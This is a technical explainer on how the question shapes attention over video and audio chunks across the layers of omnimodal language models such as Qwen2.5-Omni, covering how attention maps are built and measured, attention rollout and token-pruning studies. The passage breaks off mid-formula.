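# How the question shapes attention to video and audio across the layers of multimodal language models

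## How a model takes in a video, its sound and a question

A multimodal language model accepts pictures, video or sound as well as text. An omnimodal model takes text, video and audio together in one sequence. When a user asks such a model about a video clip, the model processes thousands of small units of picture and sound, most of which are irrelevant to the answer. The words of the question draw on these units through an operation called attention. Researchers can record attention as a number for each pair of word and unit at each layer of the network. Since 2025, a small literature, almost all of it on open models, has used these numbers to study how a model locates the relevant seconds of a video.

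Qwen2.5-Omni is the model that appears most often in this work. The Qwen Team at Alibaba released it in 2025 in sizes of roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its "Thinker" is a language model that processes the input and writes text, and its "Talker" turns the Thinker's output into speech. Attention from the question to the video takes place in the Thinker.

### From frames and sound to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers in the 7B version and 2,048 in the 3B version, and all later computation runs on these vectors. Video and sound have no such vocabulary, so separate networks called encoders turn them into vectors of the same length. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the vision encoder comes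 from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model of the same family, and the audio encoder derives from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, *OmniFocus*, 2026).

Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder cuts each frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and treats each pair of consecutive frames as one unit. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the squares then pass through 32 layers. In all but four of these layers, each square exchanges information only with others in the same window of 112 by 112 pixels. A merging step then joins each block of four neighbouring squares, and a two-layer network projects the result to the width of the language model's text vectors. Each video token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels across two frames.

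The number of tokens depends heavily on picture size. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) gives an example in which eight frames of 700 by 1,092 pixels become 3,900 tokens, or 975 for each pair of frames. Experiments on omnimodal models usually use much lower resolution. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) sampled two frames a second and limited the grid to 12 by 12 tokens, which corresponds to a picture of about 336 by 336 pixels.

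Qwen2.5-Omni cuts both streams into chunks of two seconds. Within a chunk the video tokens come first and the audio tokens follow, then the next chunk begins. Park, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniDrop*, write the whole input as

$$X = [\,T_{\text{sys}},\; V_1, A_1,\; V_2, A_2,\; \dots,\; V_m, A_m,\; T_{\text{question}}\,]$$

where $T_{\text{sys}}$ is the system text (standing instructions that precede every conversation), $V_i$ and $A_i$ are the video and audio tokens of chunk $i$, and $T_{\text{question}}$ is the user's text about the video.

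In their experiments, each two-second chunk holds 288 video tokens and 50 audio tokens. At two frames a second, a chunk has four frames, which form two pairs, and each pair gives one of the 144-token grids described above. Each audio token spans 40 milliseconds. A minute of video contains 30 chunks and so 10,140 tokens in total, consistent with the "more than 10k" that Park and colleagues report. Video tokens outnumber audio tokens by almost six to one, which matters when comparing the attention that the two receive.

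An answer may need only a small part of this material. For example, Suharitdamrong and colleagues ask the model, "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?" If the speech and the opening of the notebook both fall inside one chunk of a one-minute clip, the evidence is in 338 of the 10,140 tokens, or about 3 per cent.

Giving audio and video vectors the same length does not by itself make sound and picture comparable. Park and colleagues took the encoder outputs for 64 videos and measured the cosine similarity between tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Pairs of one audio and one video token scored only between 0.0 and 0.2, and the two kinds of token occupied separate regions in a two-dimensional plot. The language model applies learned transformations before it compares tokens, so it may recover matches that raw cosine similarity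 misses. Still, the result suggests that it is mostly the language model's layers that relate sound and picture to each other and to the question.

### Attention, heads and layers

The language model is a stack of decoder layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token. The query vector $q$ describes what would count as a match for this token, the key vector $k$ is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value vector $v$ is the content that passes on when they match. For token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the output $o_i$ of the head are

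$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in each vector (128 in Qwen2.5), keeps the scores in a workable range. The exponentials and the sum in the denominator form the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

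The weights always add up to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when no earlier token is a good match. A question token that spread its weight evenly over a minute of video and sound would give about 0.0001 to each token and 0.033 to each chunk. Researchers say a head attends to a chunk when the chunk receives clearly more than this even share.

The sum in the formula runs only over tokens up to and including $i$. This restriction is the causal mask. Suharitdamrong and colleagues write it into the matrix form of the same operation,

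$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V,$$

where $M$ is zero for permitted pairs and minus infinity for pairs in which the second token comes later, so that the exponential of the score vanishes. Together with the order of the input, the mask fixes who can draw on whom. An audio token can draw on the video tokens of its own chunk, whereas a video token can draw only on the audio of earlier chunks. The question stands at the end, so its tokens can draw on the entire clip, while no video or audio token can draw on the question.

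The score depends on position as well as content. Before taking the dot product, each head rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position, a technique called rotary position embedding. For video, the Qwen models split this position into time, height and width, and tie the time component to the frame's timestamp. Two chunks with identical pictures and sound can therefore receive different weights from the same question because they lie at different distances from it.

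Every layer of the 7B model has 28 query heads, each with its own weights. To save memory, groups of seven heads share one set of key and value vectors, which is called grouped-query attention. The model has 28 layers, so a single question produces 784 separate attention patterns over the same clip, and any statement about "the attention of the model" describes a selection or an average of them.

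What a layer does with the outputs of its heads is easiest to follow in the notation of Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, who trace generated words back to video, audio and text positions in nine open models. In simplified form, a layer updates the vector $x$ of a token in two steps:

$$x \leftarrow x + a(x_{\text{all}}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + m(x).$$

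Here $a$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, each first passed through another learned matrix. Only this step brings in information from other tokens, denoted $x_{\text{all}}$. The term $m$ is a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both steps add to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so a running sum, usually called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last.

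The running sum makes attention in later layers harder to interpret. By the middle of the stack, the vector at an audio position also contains information from earlier video, earlier audio and the system text. Cascone and colleagues credit a contribution to the position a head reads from, and for this reason they warn that the information may have originated elsewhere. A high weight on the audio tokens of chunk 12 at layer 20 shows that the question tokens read from those positions, but not necessarily that they used the sound of those two seconds.

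### Prefill and decoding

The model produces an answer in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it runs the whole input through all layers in a single pass, processing all positions in parallel, and uses the vector at the last position to predict the first token of the answer. In decoding, it appends that token to the sequence, runs only the new position through the layers, and predicts the next token. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

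During decoding, the model doesn't have to process the video again because it has stored the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives the size of this store as 56 KiB per token for Qwen2.5-7B in 16-bit precision, so a minute of video and sound takes up about 550 MiB. Prefill takes a lot of computation because the number of token pairs each attention head scores grows with the square of the input length. For 10,140 tokens, each head scores about 51 million pairs.

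For short answers, prefill takes nearly all the time. Park and colleagues timed Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on WorldSense, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound, and found that prefill took 1.73 of the 1.82 seconds per question. When the answer is a single letter, the model predicts it at the last position of the input, so any selection of evidence has to happen during prefill. In a caption or a longer explanation, each new word draws on the video and audio again, so the pattern of attention can change from word to word. Studies of attention in these models differ in which of the two phases they record.

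### The two questions and the models behind the answers

Researchers mainly study which chunks the text attends to for a given question, and at which layer this becomes visible. They do this partly to check what an answer is based on, for instance whether a model that names the right speaker used the moment of speech or guessed from something else in the scene. They also want to save time and memory, since tokens that the question never draws on could be removed early.

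Most of the measurements come from three models.

| Model | Decoder layers | Query heads per layer | Key/value heads per layer | Span of one audio token | Order of video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 36 | 16 | 2 | 40 ms | two-second chunks |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 40 ms | two-second chunks |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 48 | 32 | 4 | 80 ms | by absolute time |

The head counts are those of the text models on which the three models build, and those for the largest come from *BOSCH* (2026). Qwen3-Omni-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only about 3 of its 30 billion parameters process any one token. The experts replace the feed-forward step, so its attention weights have the same meaning as in the smaller models. Its chunks have a different meaning, because Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model drops the fixed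 two-second segments and aligns sound and picture by timestamp. A chunk in an analysis of this model is therefore a stretch of time the analyst chooses.

The smallest of the three models has more layers than the middle one, so comparing them by layer number can be misleading. Counting from 0, layer 18 is halfway through the 3B model but almost two thirds of the way through the 7B model. It is safer to compare depth as a share of all layers, although this still assumes that each stage of processing takes up a similar share of the layers in each model.

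The evidence comes largely from Qwen2.5-Omni. Cao and colleagues tested only its 3B and 7B versions, as did Park and colleagues. Suharitdamrong and colleagues mainly studied the 3B version, then repeated the analysis on the 7B version and on two sizes of Video-SALMONN 2 Plus, another open audio-visual model. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) also tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, but found only one competing method with public code that supported the model. The input varies widely among the nine models that Cascone and colleagues compared. Qwen2.5-Omni receives two frames a second, video-SALMONN 2 Pro receives ten, and VideoLLaMA2.1 receives only eight frames from the whole clip.

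Newer designs differ more from the running case. Qwen3.5-Omni still interleaves audio with video, but *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes explicit timestamps among the tokens and inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), only six of the 24 layers in the 2B version of Qwen3.5 use full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation and does not compute a softmax weight for each pair of tokens, so only the six full-attention layers have a map of the kind described here.

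## How a layer-by-layer attention map is made and measured

For a one-minute clip, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B computes about 40 billion attention weights during prefill, one for each layer, head and permitted pair of tokens. A typical map in a paper would have only 28 by 30 numbers for this clip, with a row for each layer and a column for each chunk. To make it, researchers choose which tokens' attention to read, average over heads, pool the tokens of each chunk and rescale the result. Researchers often make these choices differently, even when they study the same model.

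Let $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ at head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The basic form of the map is

$$s_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|\,H}\sum_{i \in R}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in C_c}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}, \qquad p_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{s_c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{b} s_b^{(\ell)}},$$

where $R$ is the set of tokens whose attention the researchers read, $H$ is the number of heads and $C_c$ is the set of tokens in chunk $c$. The score $s_c$ is the average attention mass that falls on the chunk, and $p_c$ is the chunk's share of the mass on all chunks together. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-modal Compression can be Surprisingly Simple*, compute their maps this way, with the tokens of the answer as $R$.

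### Which tokens to read from

Park and colleagues average attention over all text tokens, which on a multiple-choice benchmark include the answer options as well as the question. If a question has 12 tokens and each of its four options has 10, then 40 of the 52 rows in the average come from options, 30 of them from wrong ones. A peak in such a map may therefore mark a moment that fits a wrong answer.

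Reading only the question avoids this problem, but the causal mask keeps each question word from using the words after it. In "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?", the attention from "Who" can't depend on "notebook" at any layer. Only the last tokens have access to the whole question. In *Allocation Before Ranking*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure attention from the question text, leaving out the system text and the answer prefix. Their compression method uses only the last four tokens of the question. A plain average over the question's words also gives "the" as much influence as "notebook", so some methods favour words whose own attention is concentrated.

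*FastAV* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes tokens based on a single row, that of the last input token. The model uses this position to predict the first token of the answer, so the row is close to the decision. But much of the relevant information may already have reached the earlier question tokens, and the last token can pick it up there without attending to the video.

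The model generates answer tokens during decoding. Their attention rows are informative for captions but less useful for a one-letter answer, because the model computes the letter's row only after choosing the letter. Maps made from answer tokens and from question tokens can therefore differ at the same layer without contradicting each other.

Some researchers want a map that does not depend on the question. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) measures how much attention each audio token receives from other audio positions. The question comes after the audio in the prompts, so it cannot affect this attention. In seven models, a linear formula applied to the encoder's output predicts this attention before the language model runs. Such a map can show which sounds stand out in general, but not which ones answer a particular question.

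The choice of rows can make little difference to accuracy. Liang and colleagues used attention at the middle layer of the 3B model to decide which video tokens to keep, and compared text rows with audio and video rows. With 35 per cent of tokens left, accuracy on WorldSense was 45.8 per cent with text rows and 45.3 per cent with audio and video rows. On AVUT, a benchmark of questions about sound, the figures were 62.8 and 63.0 per cent. The maps may still have differed, since a model can often answer from several different subsets of a video.

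### From heads and tokens to chunks

Most studies average attention over heads, which can hide a signal present in only a few heads. Suppose that one of the 28 heads in a layer places 0.8 of its weight on the right chunk, while the other 27 spread theirs evenly over 30 chunks. The average for the right chunk is 0.06, less than twice the even share of 0.033. This case is realistic. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) blocked text-to-video attention in one head at a time and found that the ability to place an event in time depends mostly on a small set of heads.

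Researchers either add up the attention weights within a chunk or take their mean. Nearly all chunks in Qwen2.5-Omni have the same number of tokens, so for whole chunks the two methods give maps of the same shape. The maps differ when the number of tokens varies, as it does after pruning or between video and audio. If the 288 video tokens of a chunk receive 0.10 of the weight and its 50 audio tokens receive 0.05, then video has twice the total weight, but each audio token receives on average almost three times as much as each video token. It would be fair to say that the model attends more to video or that it attends more to audio, depending on whether the weights are summed or averaged.

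Segment length also varies. Liang and colleagues use windows of one pair of frames, which is half of a two-second chunk sampled at two frames a second.

The raw weights add up to one over the entire input, including the system text and the earlier words of the question. Dividing each chunk's weight by the total for all chunks, as in $p_c$, makes layers easier to compare but hides how much of the attention goes to the clip. A chunk with a share of 0.5 may hold only 5 per cent of a layer's attention if 90 per cent goes to text.

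The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Guo and colleagues normalise each question token's row in each head within one modality before averaging, to stop the overall preference for audio from affecting the ranking of tokens. This also changes how much each question word counts. Suppose one word has 0.20 of its weight on the video, all of it on chunk 1, and another has 0.02, all of it on chunk 2. Averaging first gives chunk 1 91 per cent of the attention on the video, whereas normalising each row first gives each chunk half.

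The last step is to rescale the scores for display. Park and colleagues normalise the chunk scores in their pictures to make the patterns easier to see. If a plotting program rescales each layer so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, shares of 0.032, 0.033 and 0.034 become 0, 0.5 and 1. A nearly flat layer can then look as selective as a sharply peaked one. These pictures show where the maximum is, but a separate measure is needed to show how pronounced it is.

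### Measures of concentration

The most common measure is top-20% recall, the share of total attention weight that goes to the fifth of tokens receiving the most. It is 0.2 when attention is spread evenly and 1 when it all goes to a single token. Park and colleagues calculate it separately for audio and video and exclude the system text. The measure also works for chunks, with chunk scores in place of token weights.

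Another measure counts the chunks needed to cover 80 per cent of the mass, starting from the most attended. With even attention, this takes 80 per cent of the chunks, or 24 out of 30. Normalised entropy uses the whole distribution instead of one cut-off:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{T} p_c \log p_c}{\log T},$$

where $T$ is the number of chunks. It is 1 for even attention and 0 if one chunk receives everything.

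A small example shows how these measures can disagree. Ten tokens in five chunks have the weights (0.30, 0.02), (0.05, 0.05), (0.20, 0.10), (0.04, 0.04) and (0.10, 0.10). The top fifth of tokens are the two with weights 0.30 and 0.20, so token recall is 0.50. The chunk totals are 0.32, 0.10, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.20, so the top fifth of chunks is a single chunk holding 0.32. The peak is in chunk 1.

Now suppose the first token is an attention sink, a token that draws much attention regardless of the question or its own content. Sinks often occur near the beginning of a sequence. Removing this token leaves 0.70 of the weight. Chunk 1 falls to 0.02, and the peak moves to chunk 3, which has 0.30 of the remaining 0.70, or 0.43.

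| Measure | Even attention | Example | Example without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20% recall over tokens | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Top-20% recall over chunks | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Chunks needed for 80% of the mass | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Normalised entropy over chunks | 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Most attended chunk | none | 1 | 3 |

Removing one token makes attention look less concentrated when measured by tokens but more concentrated when measured by chunks. (A fifth of the nine remaining tokens is 1.8, rounded here to two.) The number of chunks needed for 80 per cent doesn't change. Entropy is hard to interpret near its upper end. In the full example it is 0.92, although the most attended chunk has four times the mass of the least attended. In a 30-chunk clip, attention spread equally over half of the chunks, with none on the rest, still has an entropy of 0.80.

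Random scores alone can produce token recall well above 0.2, so such a value does not show that a model has found anything. Suppose that the scores before the softmax are independent across tokens and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential turns moderate differences in score into large differences in weight, so the top fifth of tokens captures about 56 per cent of the mass. Adding up the weights of all 338 tokens in a chunk largely cancels out the random differences, and the top fifth of chunks captures only about 22 per cent. A layer can thus be sparse over tokens and almost even over time. Real neighbouring tokens resemble each other, which weakens the cancellation, but token recall and chunk recall still measure different things. Park and colleagues measure token recall in their layer-by-layer curves, and Liang and colleagues mainly measure chunk recall.

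Averaging attention weights before measuring recall lowers the result. If the attention from each of two question words falls entirely on a different fifth of the tokens, each row has a recall of 1, but their average has a recall of 0.5. Averaging maps over many videos also lowers recall, unless the important moments fall in the same place in all of them.

### What a weight leaves out

In the attention formula, token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to a head's output, but the map keeps only the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. A token with a larger weight can therefore contribute less than one with a smaller weight, depending on the length of their value vectors. For example, a token with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 6 adds one of length 0.6.

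A token's contribution also depends on the direction of its value vector. Two tokens with equal weights and opposite value vectors cancel out, but look like a strong peak on the map. A contribution may point in a direction that later layers do not use for the answer. Every head passes its output through its own part of a learned matrix, and heads in different groups use different value vectors. Equal weights at two heads can therefore have different effects, but averaging over heads treats them as the same.

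The map also leaves out the mixing of information between positions in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how much this matters in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The correlation between the ranking of words by attention and the ranking by this measure of importance was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

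### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a correction. It follows attention back to the input by multiplying the maps of successive layers. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ averaged over heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each vector that a layer carries over unchanged. In the form that Jung and colleagues use for audio-visual models,

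$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \alpha A^{(\ell)} + (1-\alpha) I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \tilde{A}^{(\ell)}\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)},$$

where the plain $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the layers count from 1. Abnar and Zuidema set it to 0.5. The entry $R^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ estimates how much of the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ comes from input token $j$, by whatever route.

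In an example with one video token, one audio token and one question token, the audio token places 0.8 of its first-layer attention on the video token and 0.2 on itself, while the other two attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the question token places 0.6 on the audio token and 0.4 on itself, so the raw map of that layer shows no attention from the question to the video. Rollout with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the question token a weight of 0.18 on the audio token and 0.12 on the video token, because part of what it read at the audio position came from the video.

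In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with importance rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last. That model had no causal mask, however, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the beginning of the sequence in a decoder. This effect can be strong even when attention is uniform. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, one layer of rollout with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the average source position's distance from the start to about three quarters of what it was. After 14 layers, the average source for a token at the end of the input lies less than 2 per cent of the way into the sequence.

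Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in VideoLLaMA2, an audio-visual model with 28 layers. From layer 14 on, rollout concentrated on the earliest tokens, whereas the raw weights at layers 4, 14 and 24 showed no clear pattern. They took this as evidence that early tokens carry the essential information. However, the mask alone could produce much of this pattern. Also, because all video tokens precede all audio tokens in this model, a preference for early positions is also a preference for video. Separating these explanations would require correcting rollout for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

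*AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a causal image-and-text model. Rollout from the tokens of the target text produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout's average precision in locating objects was 43.6, compared with 65.5 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

Multiplying many maps can also erase the differences between rows. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient,

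$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|,$$

which is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no source token in common. In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic data, the rows became more alike with depth. They prove that when $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to a single shared profile. If the same happens in a multimodal model, it hardly matters whether one reads the row of "notebook" or of "Who", and the map can say little about how individual question words select evidence. Rollout also still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so Biccari and colleagues present it as a description of how attention spreads and not as a causal explanation of the output.

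### Fast kernels and recomputed rows

Models do not normally store their attention maps. In 16-bit precision, the full square matrices for a one-minute clip would occupy 5.8 GB per layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, or about 160 GB for all 28 layers. Writing them to a GPU's main memory and reading them back would also take longer than much of the arithmetic.

Fast attention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the operation on the processor, avoid this. FlashAttention-2, the one most of these studies use, loads small blocks of query, key and value vectors into fast on-chip memory. It computes the scores for a block, adds the weighted value vectors to a running output and discards the scores. The softmax needs a sum over the whole row, which is not available until the last block, so the kernel keeps a running total and rescales the output as the total grows. At the end, it has the exact output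 and one number per row and head, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$L_i = \log \sum_{n \le i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}\right).$$

This number is enough to recover any weight the researchers want, since

$$\alpha_{ij} = \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} - L_i\right).$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, $L$ is 2.41, and the first weight is $\exp(2 - 2.41)$, or about 0.67. A 30-token question requires about 304,000 weights per head for the one-minute clip, which is 0.6 per cent of the 51 million the head computes in prefill.

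Liang and colleagues wrote a kernel that does this in blocks of 32 query vectors and 64 key vectors. It adds up the recovered weights for each key token as it goes, so it never stores even the selected rows. A final step averages the totals over heads and question tokens. Scoring inside the language model took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 28.4 for a version that builds the full matrix. The single row that Jung and colleagues use needs no stored denominator, because the complete row can be computed from one query vector and all the key vectors.

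The saving disappears when many rows are needed. A minute of audio has 1,500 tokens, and when Park and colleagues tried to build the map from audio to video, the 7B model ran out of memory on an H100 processor, so they made the comparison only on the 3B model. Rollout is even more demanding because it needs every row of every earlier layer. Jung and colleagues therefore computed it in advance on 100 samples, used the result to set a fixed cut-off position, and read only the last token's row when the model was in use.

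## How the question changes which chunks are attended to

Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same video with two different questions. The first, "Who said in the video that '...'?", is about a speaker who appears early. The second, "In which part of the video does the man with ... appear?", has its answer in a later part. For each question, they plotted the average attention from the text to each chunk's tokens at layers 3, 14 and 22 (11, 50 and 79 per cent of the model's depth). Over these layers, attention gathered on the early chunks for the first question and on later chunks for the second. Plots of layers 9, 19 and 31 in the 3B version also showed attention focused on the right chunks.

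This example covers only one video and two questions, and the plots show rescaled scores. Liang and colleagues found that in the 3B model, attention from the answer tokens stays spread over most of the video until about layer 31, so a peak at layer 19 may be a slight preference enlarged by rescaling. The questions also differ in kind, since one is about speech and the other about appearance. Still, a fixed preference for early positions, or for a loud or striking scene, would have produced nearly the same map for both questions.

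### Why only the text tokens can differ

In Qwen2.5-Omni, as in the video language models that *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) describes, the question comes after the clip. Together with the causal mask, this order has a strict consequence. Let $x_j^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $j$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Under the mask, the layer computes the next vector from positions up to $j$ alone:

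$$x_j^{(\ell+1)} = F^{(\ell)}\!\left(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_j^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Video and audio tokens come before the question, so they cannot attend to it. Their vectors entering layer 0 are the same whichever question follows, so the vectors leaving it are also the same, and this reasoning applies to every later layer, apart from rounding errors. A model can therefore process a clip once, store the key and value vectors, and reuse them to answer several questions.

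The question can then change the distribution of attention over the clip only through the query vectors of the text. For a question token $i$ and two clip tokens $j$ and $n$, the softmax denominator cancels out of the ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{in}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_n)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Only $q_i$ varies with the question. Suppose the two key vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. A query vector of (1, 0) gives scores of 2 and 0, which become weights of 0.88 and 0.12 if there are no other tokens. A query vector of (0, 1) reverses the weights, although the clip is the same.

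At layer 0, a query vector depends only on the word and its position. The word "notebook" has the same query vector in "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?" as in "What colour is the notebook?", apart from a small rotation for its different position. An attention map averaged over all the words can still differ between these questions because they contain different words, but it can't reflect how the words combine. The markers that follow the question and open the model's turn are identical in every prompt. For two questions of equal length, these markers must therefore divide their layer-0 attention among the chunks in exactly the same way, which researchers can use to check their code.

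From layer 1 on, the vector of "opened" can contain information from "before" and "notebook", so its query vector can depend on the three words together. By then, the vectors of the question tokens also contain information from the clip. If the vector of "man" contains information about a red jacket from chunk 3, its query vectors in later layers may match the same jacket in chunk 20. The mask doesn't determine how many layers this takes.

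Measurements of internal vectors are consistent with this account. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, fitted a linear formula to predict from the vector at the last input position whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer the question. At the input to layer 0, this vector is the same whatever the video shows, so the formula cannot do better than chance. Its predictions were better than chance after the first layer and improved with depth.

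Attention also depends on the key vectors, which don't change with the question. A query vector from the word "first" can match the right frames only if their key vectors contain information about order. In examples from *Map the Flow* (2025), question words such as "first", "down" and "left" attended to video tokens that fitted their meaning. When the researchers blocked the exchange of information between frames, the attention maps for different frames became indistinguishable. The question words were the same in both conditions, so a precise question is not enough to produce a selective map.

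### When the clip's tokens depend on the question

The derivation fails if the question comes before the clip, because the video and audio tokens can then attend to the question, and their key and value vectors may change with it as well. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran some of their video models with the question first, and results from such prompts aren't directly comparable with those from Qwen2.5-Omni's usual order. In a conversation, a second question about the same clip still leaves the clip's vectors unchanged. But if the user sends a new clip after the first question, the new clip's tokens can attend to that question.

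It also fails when a method removes tokens according to their relevance to the question. The method in *One Token per Highly Selective Frame* (2026) splits a video into segments, attaches the question to each, and removes the frames that receive the least attention from the question. The remaining tokens then have different predecessors for different questions, so their vectors diverge in later layers. The same is true of Park and colleagues' pruning method, which removes tokens inside the decoder.

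Finally, two questions about the same recording can give the decoder different video tokens from the start. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) describes a method that usually encodes frames in pairs, but encodes a frame on its own when the question names that frame. For questions about motion, the method keeps the pairs. An encoder that takes the question as an input would also make the tokens depend on the question.

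### Relevant sound and relevant pictures

A single map over chunks combines visual and audio evidence, which may occur at different times. A referee's whistle, for example, may come several seconds before the hand signal that explains it. In *OmniScope*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that such mismatches are common. They scored every frame against the question with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and every second of sound with CLAP, its counterpart for audio. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two series of scores. For 1,197 question-video pairs from the DailyOmni benchmark, the correlations centred on zero, and 78.3 per cent lay between −0.3 and 0.3.

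Su and colleagues describe this as relevance peaking at different moments, but a rank correlation compares the two series across every second of the clip and does not measure whether their peaks differ. In a 30-second clip, two series that share their highest second but are otherwise unrelated have an expected correlation of only 0.10, so the clip would usually count as a mismatch even though the peaks coincide.

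The figure of 78.3 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the scores of a 30-second clip were independent from one second to the next, the correlation between two unrelated series would fall within the same range about 89 per cent of the time. Real scores change slowly, which makes large chance correlations more common and lowers this percentage. The measured correlations are therefore roughly what one would expect from two series that are barely related. Sound and picture may be relevant at different times, or one of the scorers may produce mostly noise at this resolution. Su and colleagues don't use CLAP in their compression method, and they consider it too coarse to score single seconds because its developers designed it for clips of several seconds or more.

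Their compression experiments give some independent support. With about 45 per cent of tokens left in the 3B model, scoring sound and picture separately gave an average accuracy of 52.7 per cent on WorldSense and DailyOmni. Accuracy was 51.6 per cent when they kept more video tokens wherever they kept more audio tokens, and 51.7 per cent when they kept fewer there. The timing of relevant sound thus seems to have been of little use for choosing video tokens. When they used the picture to choose audio tokens, keeping more audio tokens wherever they kept more video tokens gave 52.4 per cent and keeping fewer there gave 51.7 per cent, so the picture may be a slightly better guide to the sound.

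Ignoring the mismatch can make very little difference to accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested the 7B model on DailyOmni with 35 per cent of tokens left. Accuracy was 60.32 per cent when they scored the chunks separately for audio and video, 60.14 per cent with audio scores alone, and 60.07 per cent with video scores alone. Using only one set of scores therefore lost two or three correct answers out of 1,197 questions.

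None of these results directly measures the model's own attention. To do that, researchers would need to make separate text-to-audio and text-to-video attention maps for each question, normalise each map within its modality, and compare where the maps peak. The normalisation is necessary because the question changes the overall balance between audio and video as well as the timing.

### Relevance scores computed before the decoder

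Several compression methods estimate relevance to the question before the language model runs. Cao and colleagues average the input vectors of the question's words and take the cosine similarity between this average and each audio or video token. A chunk's score for each modality is the highest similarity among its tokens of that modality. An average of input vectors ignores word order and changes little when one word is replaced. "What is on the table before the man enters?" and "What is on the table after the man enters?" differ in one word out of nine, so their chunk scores will be similar even though the evidence lies in different parts of the video. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that input vectors may not fully capture a question's intent.

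Zhong, Nie and Shan (2026), in *Omni-Prune*, combine similarity to the question with a measure that doesn't depend on it. They score token $i$ as

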